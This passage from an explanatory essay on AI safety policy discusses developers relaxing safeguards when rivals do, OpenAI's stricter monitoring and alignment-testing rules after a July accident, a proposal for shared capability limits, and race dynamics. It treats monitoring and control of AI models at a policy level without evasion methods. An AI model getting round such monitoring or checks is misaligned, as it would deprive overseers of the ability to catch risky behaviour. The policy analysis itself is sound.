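Such exceptions can be reasonable. If criminals can already get a dangerous capability from a rival's model, a second developer's safeguards protect the public much less. In the earlier example, the step might then save others 0.5 instead of 10. It would still cost 3 and save the developer 2, so society as a whole would now lose from it, as the developer already did. But if each company relaxes its rules when another does, one developer's reckless release could weaken safeguards across the industry, even where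 they were still doing some good.

After the July accident, OpenAI's rules became stricter. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol is trained or evaluated with tools, and Lehane describes a compulsory alignment test for Astra before wider use inside the company. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argued that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company also endorsed some California bills that it hadn't supported before. Competition was at least as intense as in 2025, so it can't be the only thing that determines these policies, and a visible accident can outweigh it, at least for a few months.

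On November 29, OpenAI proposed that all leading developers accept common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and show that their safeguards work before passing each limit. If everyone complied, no developer would lose customers by being the only careful one. But the proposal does not specify the exact threshold or how a developer would pass the first check. It also does not specify who would verify that a developer can spot risky behaviour in a running system, as ai-today.org points out in *OpenAI proposes shared safety rules for advanced AI* (2026).

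OpenAI has also begun to publish how well its models predict text over time, so that developers have a common measure of progress. Developers need some measure like this to tell who has reached a shared limit. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, though, the same information makes a close race more dangerous, because each team learns exactly how much safety it must give up to win. Publishing it therefore seems safer after the limits become binding than before.
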